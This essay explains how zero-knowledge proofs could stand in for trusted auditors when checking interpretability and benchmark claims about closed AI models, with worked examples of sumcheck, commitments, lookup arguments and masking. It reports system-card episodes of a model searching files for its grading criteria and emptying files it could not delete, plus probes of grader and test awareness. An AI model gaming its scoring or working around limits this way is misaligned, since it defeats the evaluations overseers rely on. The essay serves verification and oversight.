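# Zero-knowledge proofs in place of trusted interpretability auditors

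## The auditor's job and the terms needed to follow the question

Interpretability research looks inside an AI model to find out what it computes on the way to an answer. The developer of a closed model sells access to it but keeps secret its weights, the learned numbers that define it. Developers publish interpretability findings about their closed models, but nobody without the weights can check those findings. One remedy is an auditor whom the developer trusts to see the weights. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method by which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing the secret data that makes it true. The developer would attach the proof to the finding, and anyone could then check the proof without seeing the weights.

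### A claim about the inside of a closed model

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview. A system card describes a new model and the tests its developer ran before release. This one includes an episode from training in which the model was given a task and searched the file system for files about how the task would be scored. It eventually found the grading criteria. Anthropic reports that a "strategic manipulation" feature was active inside the model during the search.

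Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes an input. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as long lists of numbers between the words going in and the words coming out. For example, when Claude Mythos Preview wrote the word "find" in a search command, each layer of the network (each successive stage of its computation) held such a list. A list of a thousand numbers is a point in a space of a thousand dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space that researchers usually give a human label, in this case "strategic manipulation".

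Anthropic found this feature with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For example, it might rewrite the activation at "find" as only four units of "strategic manipulation" and two of "file search" (the numbers are invented). Anthropic trained its autoencoder on a snapshot of the model, a copy saved partway through training, using activations from a layer about two thirds of the way through the network.

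Anthropic listed concepts in advance, including deception, distress and reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored), and an automated pipeline looked for features that matched them. The company then sampled training transcripts, recorded each feature's highest value in each transcript, and flagged the transcript if that value was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set. A Claude-based pipeline clustered the flagged transcripts and discarded uninteresting clusters, such as those where the model was only reading about manipulation. People reviewed the most concerning clusters.

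Part of the claim is exact, because for a given snapshot, autoencoder and transcript, the feature's highest value either passes the threshold or does not. An outsider can read the transcript excerpt in the card and the other texts that activate the feature most strongly, and judge whether the label suits them, but cannot check the value itself. Customers receive the model's words but not its activations, and to recompute the value they would also need the snapshot, the autoencoder and the calibration set, none of which the card contains. The snapshot also differs from the model that customers use. Anthropic studied early versions and warns that their behavior may not fully represent that of the final one.

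Other claims rest on probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property off a model's activations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, has an example that is simple enough to write down. The researchers wanted to know whether the model registers, without mentioning it, that something will grade its work. They gave it a neutral prompt, "The Assistant is writing code:", and a matching prompt that mentioned a training episode and a grade. They subtracted the activations at the end of one prompt from those at the end of the other and kept the difference, *v*, as the probe. To score a transcript they took the activation *a* at each of 50 random tokens (words or pieces of words), subtracted the average activation *m*, and measured how closely the result lines up with *v*:

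score = (*a* − *m*) · *v* / (‖*a* − *m*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The score is the cosine of the angle between *a* − *m* and *v*. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if *a* − *m* is (3, 4, 0) and *v* is (0, 1, 0), the score is 4/5, or 0.8.

A high score shows that a pattern accompanies a behavior, but not whether the pattern contributes to it. To test that, researchers use ablation, in which they rerun the model with an internal component removed and see what changes. For example, they could delete the grader direction from every activation and repeat the same coding task. Anthropic did something similar, called steering, in which it pushed the activations away from the grader direction at every layer. The model then flagged fewer minor decisions as judgment calls and said less often that it was following the user's instructions. The reward it earned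 for its behavior in training also fell, and fell most under the most narrowly targeted of the steering directions. These experiments, too, used a version of the model that differs from the final one.

### Five tasks

An auditor whom Anthropic let in to check the "strategic manipulation" claim would have five things to do.

1. See the secret weights, or work on a machine that holds them. Without them there are no activations to look at.
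2. Confirm which model is under examination: whether these weights are the snapshot that the claim describes, and how that snapshot relates to the product.
3. Repeat the computation. The auditor runs the transcript through the model and the autoencoder, and compares the feature's highest value with the threshold.
4. Choose the tests, which here means the concepts, the transcripts and the calibration set.
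5. Judge what the result means, and in particular whether the feature deserves its name.

The cards show that "the model" in a published claim may mean a snapshot, a finished set of weights, or a service built from several sets, so an auditor needs to confirm which one is under examination. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), the two products have identical weights but different safeguards. Every activation in that card's analysis of the model's internals comes from an early snapshot. One product can also use several sets of weights. In the apps for the earlier Claude Fable 5, requests that trigger certain safety classifiers go to a Claude Opus model instead, and the user is notified.

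Outsiders struggle to repeat the computation even when no internals are involved. Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, found in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that outsiders cannot independently reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the June card. Some of those results depend on Anthropic's own testing frameworks and proprietary evaluation methods. Customers can at least obtain the outputs that a benchmark scores, but outsiders have no access to activations, so they cannot even try to reproduce a claim about them.

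Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) shows how much an auditor's findings can depend on the choice of tests. Anthropic measured whether the model can tell staged test scenarios from real use in two ways, with probes and by asking the model afterwards how artificial the transcript seemed. For each measure it computed the probability that a staged transcript scores higher than a real one, so one half means chance. The probes could not tell scenarios built from real sessions from the sessions themselves. Asking the model worked better on those scenarios but failed on invented ones that ran in a real coding environment, where the probes did better. An auditor who used only one of the measures would have reached a different conclusion about which tests look real to the model, even if every number in the report was correct.

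Judging the result is harder still. In another episode from Anthropic's April card, the model needed to delete some files, lacked the deletion tool because of a bug, and emptied the files instead. A feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered this. Anybody with the weights could confirm the activation value, but that would not settle whether the feature represents guilt or only reflects that the model has read a lot about guilt. The absence of an active feature is ambiguous too. Anthropic could not measure grader awareness in Claude Mythos 5 with sparse autoencoders, although probes and another tool both detected it. The company suspects that the dictionary lacked the relevant features or that its own way of interpreting features was inadequate. A proof that no grader-awareness feature was active would have been correct, but it would have been weak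 evidence that the model lacked grader awareness.

The company's own conclusions are open to dispute on similar grounds. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of the card's verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods warrant. One reason it gives is that the AI evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

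### Why the weights stay secret, and what an auditor changes

The most obvious reason to withhold weights is commercial. Weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, and companies treat them as trade secrets. Another reason is safety. In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic lists security against weight theft among its protections against chemical and biological misuse, alongside classifiers that block dangerous requests. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share their weights and differ only in the safeguards around them, so a thief with the weights would have the model without the safeguards. Both reasons are objections to requiring developers to publish their weights, and the safety objection is hard to dismiss for the strongest models.

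The remaining option is a trusted auditor, who signs a confidentiality agreement and inspects the weights on everyone else's behalf. Outsiders already do some testing of closed models. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself, but it also engages external evaluators, whose input contributes to its launch decisions.

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, are pessimistic about trusted auditors. An auditor must have access to the trade secrets, a deep understanding of how such models are trained, and security good enough to keep the secrets from leaking. They write that in many cases there is no candidate whom both the developer and the users trust. They also consider multi-party computation, in which several parties compute together on data that stays hidden. They roughly estimate that a version that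 withstands cheating participants could need up to 5 petabytes of communication to train one small eight-layer network, with about $450,000 in data-transfer fees.

Even with a suitable auditor, people who read the audit report cannot check the auditor's claim, just as they could not check Anthropic's. The confidentiality agreement protects the developer from the auditor, but readers still have to trust that the auditor received the right weights, ran the computation described, and did not go easy on a client. Trusting the auditor instead of Anthropic may well be an improvement, since the auditor has less to gain from a flattering result. But a second auditor who doubts the first has to obtain the same access and start again.

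### What a proof would offer instead

In a cryptographic proof, the developer is the prover, who makes the proof, and the public is the verifier, who checks it. Before proving anything about its weights, the developer must publish a commitment, a short value that fixes secret data without revealing it. According to Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, a commitment must be hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the data, and binding, meaning that the developer cannot later produce different data that matches it. Anthropic could, for instance, publish a hash of a snapshot's weights on the day it examined them. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and nobody knows how to find a second file with the same fingerprint.

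The statement is the public claim that the developer proves, and the witness is the secret data that makes it true. For the episode with the grading criteria, the statement could be "the weights behind this commitment, run on this transcript, push this feature above this threshold", and the witness would be the weights. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that the statement is true and reveals nothing else about the witness. A reader of the system card would learn only that the feature passed the threshold.

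Soundness is the guarantee that a false statement passes the check only with negligible probability. If the feature had stayed below the threshold, Anthropic could not have produced a proof that a verifier would accept without extreme luck or a break in the underlying cryptography.

Balan and colleagues point out that proving a statement true differs from proving that one knows the witness. Their example is SHA-256, a hash function that turns any input into 256 bits. There are more 257-bit inputs than possible outputs, so two of them must share a hash, and one can prove this without being able to name such a pair. Similarly, a file of weights is vastly longer than its hash, so countless other files share that hash, and some of them may well define a network that gives whatever result the developer would like. A proof that suitable weights merely exist would therefore be close to worthless.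 The proof has to show that the developer holds them, and the difficulty of finding a second file with the same hash then keeps the developer from substituting another network.

A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof of this kind that is also short, quick to check and complete in itself, so that the verifier never has to exchange messages with the prover. A journalist could download one years after the developer made it and check it without asking anyone's permission. In the system that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built, checking a proof takes about 10 milliseconds. They write the general form as a computation *F*(*x*, *w*), in which *x* is public and *w* is private. Adding a commitment *C* and a published result *y* gives the sentence that a developer would have to prove:

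"I know weights *w* that match the commitment *C*, and *F*(*x*, *w*) = *y*."

For the claim about Claude Mythos Preview, *x* is the transcript, *F* runs the model, then the autoencoder, and compares the feature's highest value with the threshold, and *y* is the answer "yes". The question is which of the auditor's five tasks a proof of that statement can replace: seeing the weights, confirming which model they belong to, repeating the computation, choosing the tests, or judging the result. The answer depends partly on engineering, since *F* has to cover a very large model and somebody has to pay for the proof. It also depends on who picked *F* and *x*, and on whether *C* belongs to the model that customers are using.

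## How a hidden network's computation is proved

Running *F* on a transcript takes trillions of multiplications with weights that the verifier never sees, and the prover has to show that all of them came out right. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a system with which a provider commits to a model and then proves that a response came from it. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, sets out a comparable system for models with public weights and gives the range of every number in it, so its steps are easy to follow in detail. In both systems the prover does five things:

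1. Convert the network to an integer model, a whole-number version that gives exactly one result for each input.
2. Commit to the integer weights.
3. Run the integer model and commit to the intermediate values.
4. Prove that each layer's values follow from the layer before.
5. Combine the layer proofs into one.

### Whole numbers in place of floating point

A proof needs a function with a single right answer, but models normally run in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation, so the result depends on the order of the operations. With three significant digits, adding 1000 + 4 + 4 from the left gives 1000, because 1004 rounds back to 1000 each time. Adding the two fours first gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. Solberg notes that the order changes with the software and with how many requests the chip handles together.

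The developer scales the weights by powers of two and rounds them to whole numbers. In Sable, weights and the inputs to ordinary matrix products are whole numbers from −127 to 127. For example, the weights 0.30, −0.12 and 0.05 become 77, −31 and 13 after multiplication by 256 and rounding. The program stores the factor 256 separately, divides by it after the matrix product, and rounds the result by a fixed rule. The proof covers only this integer model, which differs slightly from the original network and is somewhat less accurate. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the conversion by checking random samples of the floating-point run to within a rounding tolerance.

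The prover then runs the integer model on the transcript and commits to the intermediate values, which cryptographers call the trace. For 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the trace has about 600 billion values, too many to fit in the memory of any single machine Solberg used. Sable's prover stores only the values that pass from one layer to the next and recomputes the others when it needs them.

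### Proving a matrix product

All the arithmetic in the proof is modulo a prime *p*, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by *p*. This example uses *p* = 101, so 166 becomes 65. Suppose a layer multiplies a weight matrix *W* with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by an activation matrix *X* with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product *Y* has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). *W* and *X* are secret, and *Y* is public for now.

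The verifier could ask about one entry of *Y*, but a prover who falsified a single entry of a large matrix would probably escape. The remedy is to turn each matrix into a formula that spreads every entry over many points. Number the rows and columns 0 and 1, and define

*W̃*(*r*, *s*) = (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*)·*W*(0,0) + (1 − *r*)*s*·*W*(0,1) + *r*(1 − *s*)·*W*(1,0) + *rs*·*W*(1,1)

The tilde marks this formula, which is called the multilinear extension of *W*. When *r* and *s* are 0 or 1 it returns the matrix entry, so *W̃*(0, 1) = 2. But it also has a value at *r* = 3, where the matrix has no row, and that value depends on all the entries at once. For larger matrices one writes the row and column numbers in binary and gives each digit its own variable. The rule for matrix products carries over to every *r* and *s*:

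*Ỹ*(*r*, *s*) = Σ*ₖ* *W̃*(*r*, *k*) · *X̃*(*k*, *s*)

In the example, *k* takes only the values 0 and 1. *W̃*(*r*, *k*) simplifies to 1 + 2*r* + *k*, and *X̃*(*k*, *s*) simplifies to 5 + 2*k* + *s*. Adding their products for *k* = 0 and *k* = 1 gives 19 + 24*r* + 3*s* + 4*rs*, which is *Ỹ*(*r*, *s*).

The sumcheck protocol uses this identity to replace a claim about a sum with a claim about a single random point. With an honest prover, the protocol works as follows.

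1. The verifier picks *r* = 3 and *s* = 5 at random and works out *Ỹ*(3, 5) = 166, which is 65 modulo 101.
2. The prover sends the polynomial *g*(*k*) = *W̃*(3, *k*) · *X̃*(*k*, 5) = (7 + *k*)(10 + 2*k*) = 70 + 24*k* + 2*k*². The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 70 + 96 = 166, again 65.
3. The verifier picks *t* = 4 at random and works out *g*(4) = 198, which is 97.
4. The prover reports *W̃*(3, 4) = 11 and *X̃*(4, 5) = 18. Their product is 198, so the verifier accepts.

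Suppose the prover falsifies one entry of *Y*, claiming that the bottom right is 51. The verifier calculates *Ỹ*(3, 5) = 181, or 80 modulo 101. The correct *g* adds up to 65, so the prover cannot send it. It sends 70 + 39*k* + 2*k*² instead, which adds up to 80. At *t* = 4 this false polynomial gives 258, or 56, but the true product is 97, so the verifier rejects the claim.

Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so even the best false quadratic goes undetected for only 2 of the 101 values of *t*. The prover also escapes if the false *Ỹ* matches the true one from the start. The two differ by *rs*, which is zero if the verifier picks *r* = 0 or *s* = 0, as in 201 of the 10,201 possible pairs. Together, these give the prover a chance of just under 4 percent of escaping detection.

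Sable picks each random value in its sumchecks from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities. If *k* runs over 8,192 values, the sumcheck takes 13 rounds, one for each binary digit of *k*, and a false sum passes with probability at most 26 in 2¹²⁴, which is less than one in 10³⁵.

The sumcheck also takes much less computation than the multiplication it checks. Applying one 5,120-by-5,120 matrix in Qwen2.5-32B to 4,096 tokens takes about 100 billion multiplications, while the corresponding sumcheck takes on the order of 50 million.

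### Opening one value of a hidden matrix

At the end of the exchange, the prover reported that *W̃*(3, 4) = 11, but nothing so far stops it from making up that number. A plain hash of the weights would fix *W*, but the verifier would need to see the whole file to check the value against it. A polynomial commitment also fixes *W*, and it lets the prover later prove the value of *W̃* at any one point.

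Sable builds its commitment from hashes. It first encodes each column of weights with a Reed–Solomon code, which treats the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial and records the polynomial's value at twice as many points as there are weights. Two different polynomials of this size agree at fewer than half of the points, so changing a single weight changes more than half of the encoded values. The prover hashes the encoded values in small groups, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, forming a Merkle tree. The commitment is a hash of the top of this tree. To reveal one encoded value later, the prover sends it with the neighboring hashes on the path to the top, and the verifier uses them to recompute the top.

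To open a value of *W̃*, the prover repeatedly folds the list of weights in half. For the weights (1, 2, 3, 4) and the point (3, 4), the first fold combines each pair of neighbors using the factors 1 − 4 and 4, which gives −3·1 + 4·2 = 5 and −3·3 + 4·4 = 7. The second uses 1 − 3 and 3, and gives −2·5 + 3·7 = 11, which is *W̃*(3, 4). The same folds work on the encoded lists. The prover commits to encodings of the shorter lists, and the verifier checks at 153 random positions that each encoding follows from the one before. (Sable folds at fresh random numbers instead of the point's coordinates, and uses another sumcheck to connect the result to the requested point.) By Solberg's analysis, a false opening passes all 153 checks with probability about 2⁻⁷³. Older systems often use other commitments; *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023), for example, uses Pedersen commitments, which come from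 elliptic curves.

### Non-linear steps and lookup tables

Between its matrix products, a network applies functions that are not sums and products, and these are awkward to prove. The simplest is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In Sable, commitments, lookups and row-by-row checks account for almost all of the proving work.

Sun and colleagues handle ReLU by having the prover commit to two extra values for each input *z*: its absolute value *a*, and a bit *b* that is 1 if *z* is positive and 0 if it is negative. Then *z* = *a*(2*b* − 1), and the output is *ab*. For *z* = −3, the prover supplies *a* = 3 and *b* = 0, and the output is 0. But a dishonest prover could supply *a* = −3 and *b* = 1, which also satisfies the first equation and makes the output −3. So the prover must also show that *a* is not negative. In arithmetic modulo 101, for example, −3 is the same number as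 98, so "not negative" has to mean that *a* lies in an agreed range of small numbers.

Lookup tables can enforce such ranges, and they can also replace the function itself. The table lists every permitted input-output pair, and the prover shows that each pair it used is in the table. The following table covers ReLU for four inputs. The code in the third column merges each pair into one number, input + 10 · output, modulo 101. The last column counts how often the prover used each row for the inputs 2, −1 and 2.

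| Input | Output | Code *v* | Times used *m*(*v*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 22 | 2 |

The prover's three lookups have the codes *a*₁ = 22, *a*₂ = 100 and *a*₃ = 22. LogUp, a lookup method that Sable uses, checks them all with one equation:

Σ*ᵢ* 1/(*Z* − *aᵢ*) = Σ*ᵥ* *m*(*v*)/(*Z* − *v*)

The left side has one term for each lookup, and the right side has one for each table row. In an honest run, both sides equal 2/(*Z* − 22) + 1/(*Z* − 100), whatever *Z* is. The verifier picks *Z* at random and compares the two sides. Division also works modulo 101. For example, 1/14 is 65 because 14 · 65 = 910, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101.

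Suppose the prover claims that ReLU(−1) = 1. That pair has the code 9, which is not in the table. At *Z* = 23 the left side is now 1 + 65 + 1 = 67, while the right side is still 2 + 80 = 82. The prover could not have fixed this by changing the counts, since it had to commit to them before it learned *Z*, and for any set of counts the two sides agree for at most four of the 101 values of *Z*. The multiplier, here 10, must also be chosen at random after the commitment. Otherwise the prover could look for a false pair whose code matches that of a true pair.

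The prover needs only a range table to prove rounding. To round 1,003/16 to the nearest whole number *c*, the prover shows that 1,003 + 8 − 16*c* lies between 0 and 15. The result is 3 when *c* is 63, but 19 when *c* is 62 and −13 when *c* is 64, so only the correct answer passes.

Attention, the step in which a model weighs earlier tokens against each other, uses the exponential of each score's distance below the highest score in its row. In Sable, the prover supplies that highest score. The table of exponentials has no entries for negative distances, so the lookup fails if any score is higher than the claimed maximum. A separate check confirms that the claimed maximum is one of the actual scores.

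### Why the numbers must not wrap around

19 and 120 are equal modulo 101, so if the true entry of *Y* were 120, a prover could claim 19 and pass every check above. The proof establishes equations modulo *p*, but the integer model uses ordinary whole numbers. The two agree only if no value gets large enough to wrap around.

The values in Sable's equations can come close to its prime, 2,130,706,433, which is slightly less than 2³¹. Solberg chose this prime so that a number fits in one machine word. A dot product in the model sums at most 2¹⁵ products, each at most 127 · 127, so it can reach 528,515,072, just under 2²⁹. The sum of exponentials in attention can reach 2³⁰. Checking the rounding of a dot product adds terms that bring the total close to 2³¹. Solberg therefore calculates the largest possible value of every equation and shows that each stays below the prime.

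Without a bound on the sum of squares, a dishonest prover could rescale a row of activations by the wrong factor, and the error would carry through to the end of the model. The rescaling step involves doubling the row's sum of squares until the result lies between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁶. A sum of 130,050 is already too large to need doubling, but doubling it fourteen times gives 2,130,739,200, which exceeds the prime *p* by 32,767. The result modulo *p* is therefore 32,767, which is inside the permitted range. Solberg prevents this with an additional lookup that bounds the sum before the doubling.

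The number of lookups can also wrap around. In the toy example, 101 copies of one false lookup would add 101/(*Z* − 9), which is zero modulo 101, to the left side. LogUp is therefore safe only if there are fewer lookups than *p*. A Sable proof for 16,384 tokens contains about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times *p*, so Sable divides them into groups of at most 2³⁰ and counts each group separately.

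All these bounds depend on the weights lying between −127 and 127. Anyone can check this when the weights are public, but when they are secret, the commitment comes from the developer, who is the party under suspicion. Solberg proposes a one-time range proof for each model, with one lookup per weight, but has not built it. Using a larger prime is another way to make room for intermediate values. The earlier systems zkLLM and zkGPT use primes so large that one number can hold any intermediate value, but this makes the arithmetic slower. FlashProve uses a 64-bit prime.

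### Joining the layers

In the matrix example, the prover also reported that *X̃*(4, 5) = 18. *X* is the previous layer's output, not a set of weights, so the verifier treats this value as a new claim to check, like the initial claim that *Ỹ*(3, 5) = 65. A sumcheck or lookup for the previous layer reduces it to a claim about that layer's input, and this repeats until the claim is about the transcript, which is public. Sable's prover therefore works through the layers in reverse order. It collects the claims about weights and recorded values along the way, then merges them with random coefficients and proves them in one opening.

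The layers don't have to be proved in order. In zkDL, the prover commits to the inputs and outputs of every ReLU anyway, which splits the network into separate pieces. Sun and colleagues stack the matrix products from different layers and prove the whole stack with one sumcheck. Stacking *N* products adds only about log *N* to the length of the proof, whereas proving them separately would make it *N* times as long.

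The prover can also use recursion, making a second proof that the first one passes verification. Checking a proof takes less work than running the model, so the second proof can be shorter, and the prover can repeat the step. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) combines proofs recursively for a version of the DeepSeek model, producing a final proof whose size doesn't depend on the size of the computation.

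### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

So far the verifier has picked random challenges and the prover has answered them, but a zkSNARK has to work without this exchange. One Sable proof for 4,096 tokens involves about 510,000 random challenges.

The prover cannot be allowed to choose *r* and *s* itself. If it knew in advance that the verifier would ask about *r* = 3 and *s* = 5, it could lower the top left entry of *Y* by 15 and raise the bottom right one by 8. At that point, *Ỹ* multiplies the top left entry by (1 − 3)(1 − 5) = 8 and the bottom right one by 3 · 5 = 15, so the two changes cancel. The false matrix still gives *Ỹ*(3, 5) = 65, and the prover can carry out every later step of the proof honestly.

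The Fiat–Shamir method derives each challenge by hashing the statement, the commitments and all the prover's messages up to that point. For the first question, the prover hashes the statement and its commitments to get *r* and *s*. If it then changes an entry of *Y*, the hash changes and so do *r* and *s*. The verifier recomputes every hash when it checks the proof. The order of hashing is crucial, so in Sable the prover hashes the commitments to the trace and the lookup counts before deriving *Z*, and hashes each sumcheck polynomial before deriving its *t*.

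The method does give a cheating prover the new option of retrying in private. It can make a false proof, look at the resulting challenges, change something harmless and start again. With *p* = 101 and a 4 percent chance per attempt, it would succeed after about 25 attempts. Soundness therefore has to hold against a prover that retries many times. Sable also makes each attempt at the final spot checks take more computation, by requiring about 2³⁰ hash evaluations before the prover learns the 153 positions. Solberg's bound on the overall chance of success is about 2⁻¹⁰³ per hash evaluation, so a prover that computed 2⁶⁰ hashes would have only about one chance in ten trillion.

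### Masking and the leak without it

Nothing so far keeps the weights secret. In the matrix example the verifier learned that *W̃*(3, 4) = 11. If the entries of *W* are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, this says that

6*a* − 8*b* − 9*c* + 12*d* = 11

One such equation is not enough to determine the four unknowns, but each new proof about the same weights uses a different random point and gives the verifier another equation. After four proofs, the verifier can usually solve for *W*.

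Solberg has calculated how fast proofs reveal the weights in Sable, which has no masking. Each proof opens 153 random groups of four encoded values in every column of weights. The largest columns hold 2²³ weights, and any 2²³ of their 2²⁴ encoded values are enough to reconstruct them. Because some groups are opened more than once, a reader holds on average a fraction 1 − e^(−153*T*/2²²) of the encoded values after *T* proofs. This fraction reaches one half at about 19,000 proofs, compared with about 13,700 if no group were repeated. From then on, anyone who has collected the proofs can recover every weight by linear algebra. Solberg concludes that a provider who served a closed model with this prover "would therefore publish it".

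A provider who attached a proof to every response would reach that point quickly. A developer who proves only the claims in its system cards needs fewer proofs, but a claim about how often a feature is active may well cover thousands of transcripts. The proofs stay public, so the leaked information accumulates over the life of the commitment. Even one unmasked proof reveals hundreds of exact equations about each column, along with values from the trace.

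Masking hides these values behind random numbers. To mask the polynomial *g*(*k*) = 70 + 24*k* + 2*k*² from the sumcheck, the prover first chooses a random polynomial, say *q*(*k*) = 13 + 50*k* + 30*k*², commits to it, and announces that *q*(0) + *q*(1) = 5 modulo 101. The verifier then picks a random factor, say 2, and the two run the sumcheck on *g* + 2*q*. The sum to be checked is now 65 + 2 · 5 = 75, and the prover sends 96 + 23*k* + 62*k*². Its values at 0 and 1 still add up to 75, but its coefficients now depend on *q* and reveal nothing about *g*. The proof remains sound because the prover fixed *q* before learning the factor, so a false claim about *g* makes the combined claim false for all but one value of the factor.

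The prover must also mask the opened values. It usually does this by adding random entries to each column of weights before encoding it, so that a limited number of encoded values looks completely random. It also mixes random data into the hashes, so that nobody can test a guess about the weights against them. To prove that these steps hide the weights, cryptographers describe a simulator, a program that does not have the weights but produces messages that nobody can tell from the real ones. It can do this because it chooses the challenges before the answers, like the prover above who knew *r* and *s*. If nobody can tell the two sets of messages apart, the real ones cannot reveal anything about the weights beyond the truth of the statement.

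The random entries that mask a commitment run out with use, and according to Solberg, FlashProve's masked commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs. Song's commitment has no such limit, because the prover never reveals the encoded weights and instead proves, inside the main proof, that they match the commitment. Masking can add little work. Dalal reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that VEIL, a tool from Succinct, adds zero knowledge to hash-based proofs like these with about 3 percent more proving work. Solberg describes the pieces that Sable would need as standard, but says that combining them with a prover that works layer by layer requires a separate analysis.

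Even if every proof is perfectly masked, a missing proof can leak information. The developer's system may be unable to prove certain inputs, for instance because the real model and the integer model give different results on them. Whether it refuses a request then depends on secret activations. Song shows that with any refusal rate above zero, an outsider who sends enough requests can learn something about those activations. For the same reason, a proof's size and the time it takes must not depend on the secrets.

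### What the verifier holds, learns and does not learn

*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the general arrangement. A setup program turns the description of the computation into two public keys, one for making proofs and one for checking them. The checking program takes the second key, the public input and the proof, and returns yes or no.

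For the episode with the grading criteria, a reader of the system card would hold

- the commitment to the weights of the snapshot,
- the description of *F*, including its lookup tables, the feature and the threshold (or a commitment to any of these that the developer keeps secret),
- the transcript and the answer "yes",
- the proof.

Solberg warns that the verifier must not accept the lookup tables from the prover without checking them, because a prover that supplies the exponential table could fill it with wrong values and the proof would still pass.

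If the proof passes, the reader learns that the developer's statement is true of the integer model. The proof does not reveal any weights or activations, how far the feature exceeded the threshold, or anything about other transcripts.

Proof systems differ in how much of the network's architecture they reveal to the verifier. A Sable verifier needs to know the number of layers and their sizes. *Jolt Atlas* (2026), which describes another proof system, notes that such proofs could hide the architecture too. Song's design aims to reveal only upper limits on size.

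Masking doesn't hide anything that the proved statement itself reveals. If the developer proved the feature's exact value instead of only that it is above the threshold, each proof would reveal one number computed from the hidden activations. An outsider who could choose the inputs might collect enough of these numbers to learn a good deal about the weights, even though every proof is zero-knowledge.

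## Proving a test score or a training history

The simplest thing a developer can prove about a secret model is its benchmark score. *F* runs the model on every question in a dataset, marks the answers and returns the average. A verifiable evaluation is evidence that a committed model reached a stated score on a stated dataset. For a proof of how the model was trained, *F* must instead cover the updates that produced the weights, which may number in the hundreds of thousands.

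### A score as a provable statement

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, gave the first general account of verifiable evaluation. Earlier papers had mentioned proofs of accuracy, but mostly as a possible use of a prover for one kind of network. The public part of the statement consists of the commitment *C*, a dataset of inputs *xᵢ* with correct answers *yᵢ*, a marking rule and the score *s*. The witness is the weights *W*, and *f*(*xᵢ*, *W*) is the model's answer to input *xᵢ*. The developer proves:

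"I know weights *W* that match *C*, and the average mark of *f*(*xᵢ*, *W*) against *yᵢ* over the dataset is *s*."

For example, if the dataset has three questions and the model gets two right, the proof passes only for *s* = 2/3. The protocol has four steps.

1. The developer converts the model to ONNX, a standard file format for neural networks. A toolkit called ezkl turns the file into constraints, the equations that an honest run must satisfy, and produces the two keys for making and checking proofs.
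2. The developer runs the model on the dataset in the ordinary way and records each input and output.
3. For each input, the developer makes a proof that shows the output and a hash of the weights. The hash lets a reader confirm that the same weights gave every answer.
4. The developer combines the proofs and publishes them with the score.

The easiest way to combine the proofs is to put them all in one file. Readers can then check each proof and calculate the score themselves, but they also see every output, which a competitor could use to train an imitation. The alternative is a further proof that all the individual proofs pass and that their outputs average to *s*. This hides the outputs, but it also prevents readers from calculating anything else from them. South and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system whose overall accuracy hides much better results for white and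 male faces, a disparity that readers could discover from the individual outputs but not from the average.

South and colleagues tested eight kinds of model. The table gives the cost of a single run through seven of them.

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one run | Size of proving key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 715 KB |
| Random forest | 80 | 2.9 s | 276 MB |
| Simple neural network | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 14 MB |
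| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 390 MB |
| LSTM (an older kind of text model) | 29,000 | 35 s | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT (a small language model) | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 219 GB |

The time needed to make a proof depends more on the model's number of operations than on its number of parameters. nanoGPT has a quarter of the image generator's parameters but performs four times as many operations, and its proof takes about twenty times as long to make. South and colleagues found that the main limit on model size is the memory needed to hold the proving key on the machine that makes the proof. Checking a proof is faster, taking 2.7 seconds for nanoGPT and less than half a second for the others.

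Proving a benchmark score requires a proof for every question. At 3.1 seconds each, proving the small image classifier's results on the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, would take almost nine hours. A language model also needs a proof for every token it writes, so proving a 100-token answer from nanoGPT would take about 77 hours. Several machines can share the work, because the ordinary run has already produced all the tokens.

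If the developer wants to hide the answers, the proof must also cover the marking. This is easy for multiple-choice questions. In HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the marker runs the model's code, so the proof would have to cover that run. Many evaluations in system cards use a second AI model as the marker, so the proof would have to cover both models.

### Challenging an answer

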